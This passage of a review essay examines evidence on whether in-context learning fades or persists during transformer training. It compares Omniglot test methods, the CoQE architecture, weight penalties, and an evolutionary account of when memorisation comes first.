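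*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) treats the transience of ICL as a kind of underfitting. On this account, ICL is an early stage of memorisation rather than a separate ability that later disappears. A network trained on a limited set of tasks is always moving towards the solution that memorises them. Early in training, it has learned only the simplest terms of that solution, and this rough version happens to be close to the solution that works on new tasks. As training continues, the network learns the details specific to the training tasks, and its performance on other tasks gets worse.

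This would explain why networks generalise at all when their training rewards only the memorising solution. It also fits the finding that the second layer hardly changes as CIWL replaces ICL. The switch in the first layer fits less well, because it looks more like a change of method than added detail. The paper argues that transformers also follow its theory, but the theory concerns tasks that can be described by vectors, and a task with a fixed list of 12,800 labels may behave differently.

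### Claims that ICL persists

The claim that ICL persists also depends on the test. In 2023, Singh and colleagues found that raising a penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation) flattened the decline in ICL until it vanished, at least for as long as they trained. They inferred that the ICL circuit needs smaller weights than the IWL circuit does. Their evidence came from the few-shot test with labels 0 and 1 and from the absent-class test, so it shows that the networks could still learn in context. It doesn't show whether they would follow the context when it conflicted with what they had memorised, or whether they had developed CIWL.

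That gap matters most for the runs with the largest penalties. Above a strength of 0.0001, ICL faded again, but accuracy on the absent-class test stayed at zero, so neither test detected anything replacing ICL. The penalty may have damaged the network in general, as Singh and colleagues interpret it, or CIWL may have taken over without either test detecting it. A label-available test would have helped distinguish these explanations. Anand and colleagues later found that networks with a weight penalty still did poorly on rare and unseen tokens, which also limits what "persistent" can mean here.

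The 2025 finding that ICL persists when the context and query contain identical drawings rests on the more demanding swapped-label test. The two-layer network couldn't have kept its near-perfect score on that test unless ICL was both present and dominant. The result for the 12-layer network is weaker, because the comparison run with ordinary drawings hadn't completely lost ICL either when training stopped, although its curve had turned downwards, unlike that of the run with identical drawings. The ability that persisted could also be narrower than the one that fades in ordinary runs, which can match drawings by different people, because the networks trained on identical drawings only ever had to match an image to itself.

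In one of the 2025 settings, ICL faded and later returned in the two-layer network with MLP layers, even though the training data hadn't changed. Stopping midway through the run would have led to the wrong conclusion. ICL did not return in the corresponding network without MLPs. If researchers have followed a network with MLPs through only one rise and one fall of ICL, they can't be sure where it will end up. Claims that ICL persists are open to the same doubt, since a flat curve may also be temporary.

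*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* makes a claim about degree, that the grown and looped networks kept more ICL over 40 million steps than the ordinary 12-layer network. The grown network reached its full 12 layers by step 100,000, 0.25% of the way through the run. It then trained like any other 12-layer network, so its shallow start must have had a very long-lasting effect. The paper suggests that copying early layers, or applying the same layers repeatedly, makes the context-based solution harder to displace.

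This evidence comes from ten held-out characters and from the absent-class test, so it doesn't show whether in-context or in-weights learning dominates. The image encoders might also explain the higher scores, if the ordinary network's encoder specialised more strongly in the training characters. Testing trained characters with neutral and swapped labels would help settle both questions.

The same experiment contradicts Chen and colleagues on the effect of depth. The grown network scored similarly to the 4-layer network it grew from, which implies that 4 layers preserved ICL better than 12. Chen and colleagues found stronger ICL and weaker IWL in 12-layer transformers than in 4-layer ones. The training data differed, but the run lengths may matter more. Chen and colleagues measured after 100,000 steps, when a deeper network may still be ahead, while the grown-network experiment measured over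 40 million steps, which gave its networks far more time to lose ICL.

### Coexistence after 100,000 steps

Chen and colleagues also claim that a network can have strong ICL and strong IWL at the same time. They built an architecture to do this, CoQE, which encodes the context and the query separately. One module turns every drawing into a vector without using the context. A second module takes the context and produces a vector for each class that occurs in it. The weights also store a permanent vector for every class. CoQE scores each label by how well the query's vector aligns with the vector for that class, using the one produced from the context if it exists and the stored one otherwise.

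After 100,000 steps, CoQE outperformed ordinary transformers on both ICL and IWL in a range of settings. Its default version reached 91 percent on few-shot sequences with labels 0 and 1, which test ICL, and 89 percent on the absent-class test, which measures IWL. Its ICL rose quickly, dipped between 10,000 and 30,000 steps and then recovered. The recovery depended on random noise, which Chen and colleagues added to the label scores in increasing amounts during training. Without the noise, IWL reached 99.6 percent but ICL ended at 55 percent, barely above chance, because the vectors from the context stopped carrying any information that the stored vectors lacked.

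Both tests suit this design well because neither requires CoQE to select between its two sources. On the few-shot test, both candidate labels occur in the context, so both of their vectors come from the context module. On the absent-class test, the correct label doesn't occur in the context, so its vector comes from storage. The scores therefore show coexistence only in the sense that both abilities are present.

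Other tests could complicate this result. In a label-available sequence, 23 appears next to a drawing of B, so CoQE would use a vector computed from the wrong character instead of its stored vector for 23. It might then fail to output 23, even though it recalls that label easily when 23 is missing from the sequence, which would be the reverse of CIWL. On swapped labels, CoQE should follow the context if its context vectors depend on the drawings, and output the usual labels if they only reproduce the stored vectors.

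A run of 100,000 steps, a five-hundredth the length of the longest runs of 2023, is also short for a claim that the two abilities no longer conflict. The dip and recovery are encouraging, since an ordinary transformer's ICL usually kept falling once it started, but they don't rule out a slower decline later. Run length may also explain why the weight penalty from 2023 did worse here than no penalty. In the earlier paper, the penalty helped by preventing a decline late in training, so a short run would show its harm but perhaps not this benefit.

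Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with token vectors from newer Llama models. Ordinary transformers scored about 50 percent on ICL, which is chance, while CoQE scored between 65 and 80 percent. The scores come from a single point in training. In the similar 2023 experiments, ICL appeared and then faded quickly, so a score at chance could mean that ICL never emerged or that it had already disappeared.

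### When memory comes first

*An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) found that in-context learning can come either before or after in-weights learning. The paper compares in-weights learning to genetic change, which is slow and suits a stable environment, and in-context learning to flexible development within a lifetime, which helps when conditions vary and there are reliable cues to them. A water flea, for example, grows a protective helmet only if it detects the chemical traces of a predator.

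To test the comparison, they varied how stable the right answers were during training and how reliable the context was. In their Omniglot task, every character has one of two labels, and the context contains two drawings, one from the query's class. At each training step, a character keeps its label with probability $\gamma$, and each label in the context is correct with probability $\rho$. In a second task, the network sees ten points on a sine wave and has to predict another, and the waves change during training.

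Their test creates a conflict, as swapped labels do. The context follows a newly drawn set of labels or a new wave, and the researchers measure how far the output is from the context's answer ($E_{\text{ICL}}$) and from the answer that currently holds in training ($E_{\text{IWL}}$). The preference for context is

$$S_{\text{ICL}} = \frac{E_{\text{IWL}}}{E_{\text{ICL}} + E_{\text{IWL}}}.$$

A score near 1 means that the output follows the context, and a score near 0 means that it follows memory. If a network gives the context's label a probability of 0.9 and the label from memory 0.1, the two logarithmic errors are 0.11 and 2.30, and the score is 0.96. An untrained network that gives each label a probability of 0.5 scores 0.5, as does a network in which two well-developed strategies balance. The score measures only which strategy dominates, so a low value can mean either that the network hasn't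 learned to use context yet or that it has, but memory outweighs that ability. With only two possible labels, the test also does little to separate IWL from CIWL.

On Omniglot with fixed labels, networks first relied on context and then gradually shifted to memory, as in the earlier papers. On sine waves of medium stability, they started with memory and later shifted to context. Ku and colleagues argue that a network first adopts whichever strategy is easier to learn. A rough average wave is easy to store, while fitting a new wave from ten points takes a complicated circuit. For Omniglot, memorising 1,623 labels takes a long time, while matching drawings is comparatively simple. To measure how hard each strategy was to learn, they trained networks in conditions that strongly favoured it and added up the loss over the whole run. In each task, the strategy with the lower total loss was the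 one that had appeared first.

The next experiment made memorisation easier by reducing Omniglot from 1,623 characters to 100, which reversed the order of the two strategies. The network started with a score below 0.2, so it relied mostly on memory, and later switched to context. This is a convincing test of whether the network's *first* strategy depends on how easy each strategy is to learn, since only the number of characters changed.

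The later switch is harder to interpret because the labels in this experiment weren't quite fixed. The stability setting was $\gamma = 0.9995$, so each character's label changed about 25 times, on average, over the 50,000 steps. The network had to relearn labels after they changed, while the context was right 95 percent of the time throughout. Ku and colleagues believe a strategy that is harder to learn wins later if it is better in the long run. Another possible reason is that the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights, decreased over the run, so the network may have become too slow to update its memory after each change. Either way, the switch to context happened in a task where memorized labels go out of date, so it doesn't show that networks would make the same switch if labels were permanently fixed.

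Ku and colleagues found that networks trained with fixed labels and a perfectly reliable context, the condition closest to the task of Singh and colleagues, still strongly preferred context at the end. They suggest that a transformer may need almost no resources to maintain ICL, or that memorisation was too hard to learn. But the networks they describe as converged may have been at an early stage of training, in which case the result wouldn't contradict the original claim of transience. Ku and colleagues trained on 6.4 million sequences, which gives each character about 3,900 turns as the query. In the 2023 runs, which also trained the image encoder from scratch, ICL hadn't peaked after 10,000 turns per character.

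### How far the tests agree

The best defence of the original claim is that different tests eventually agree. In ordinary all-bursty training on Omniglot, accuracy falls on neutral labels and swapped labels, and rises on the label-available test. In a separate replication with four random seeds, accuracy also falls on held-out characters. Singh and colleagues noted in 2023 that the alternative tests in their appendix largely matched the standard ones in the long run. The tests could have disagreed, with swapped labels showing a complete takeover by memory while accuracy on neutral labels stayed near 100 percent permanently. Defects in the individual tests don't easily explain the agreement. A specialised encoder can't explain a decline on trained characters when the encoder is frozen, and stronger memory alone can't explain a decline on neutral labels.

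The tests show the same direction of change but give different results for when ICL disappears, how much of it is lost and what replaces it. Between 3 million and 20 million sequences, the same network could count as having lost ICL or still having it, depending on the test. The absent-class test is only weak evidence for the shared direction, since its scores rose slowly in 2023 and hardly at all in 2025. The direction also depends on the kind of training. Identical drawings, weight penalties and changing labels all altered how learning progressed, and in one network with MLPs the direction reversed without any intervention.

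These objections don't refute the decline in the networks where researchers observed it, but they do undermine any claim that it happens at a single point in training. This matters for the practical advice in the 2023 paper. Singh and colleagues recommended tracking ICL during training and, if necessary, stopping before it fades, because developers of small language models often train for very long and might not notice the loss. How early to stop would depend on what the network is for. A developer who needs it to label new classes from a few examples could continue well past the point where swapped-label accuracy collapses. But if the network has to follow a context that contradicts what it learned in training, the developer would need to stop before that collapse, even though the neutral-label score is still high then.
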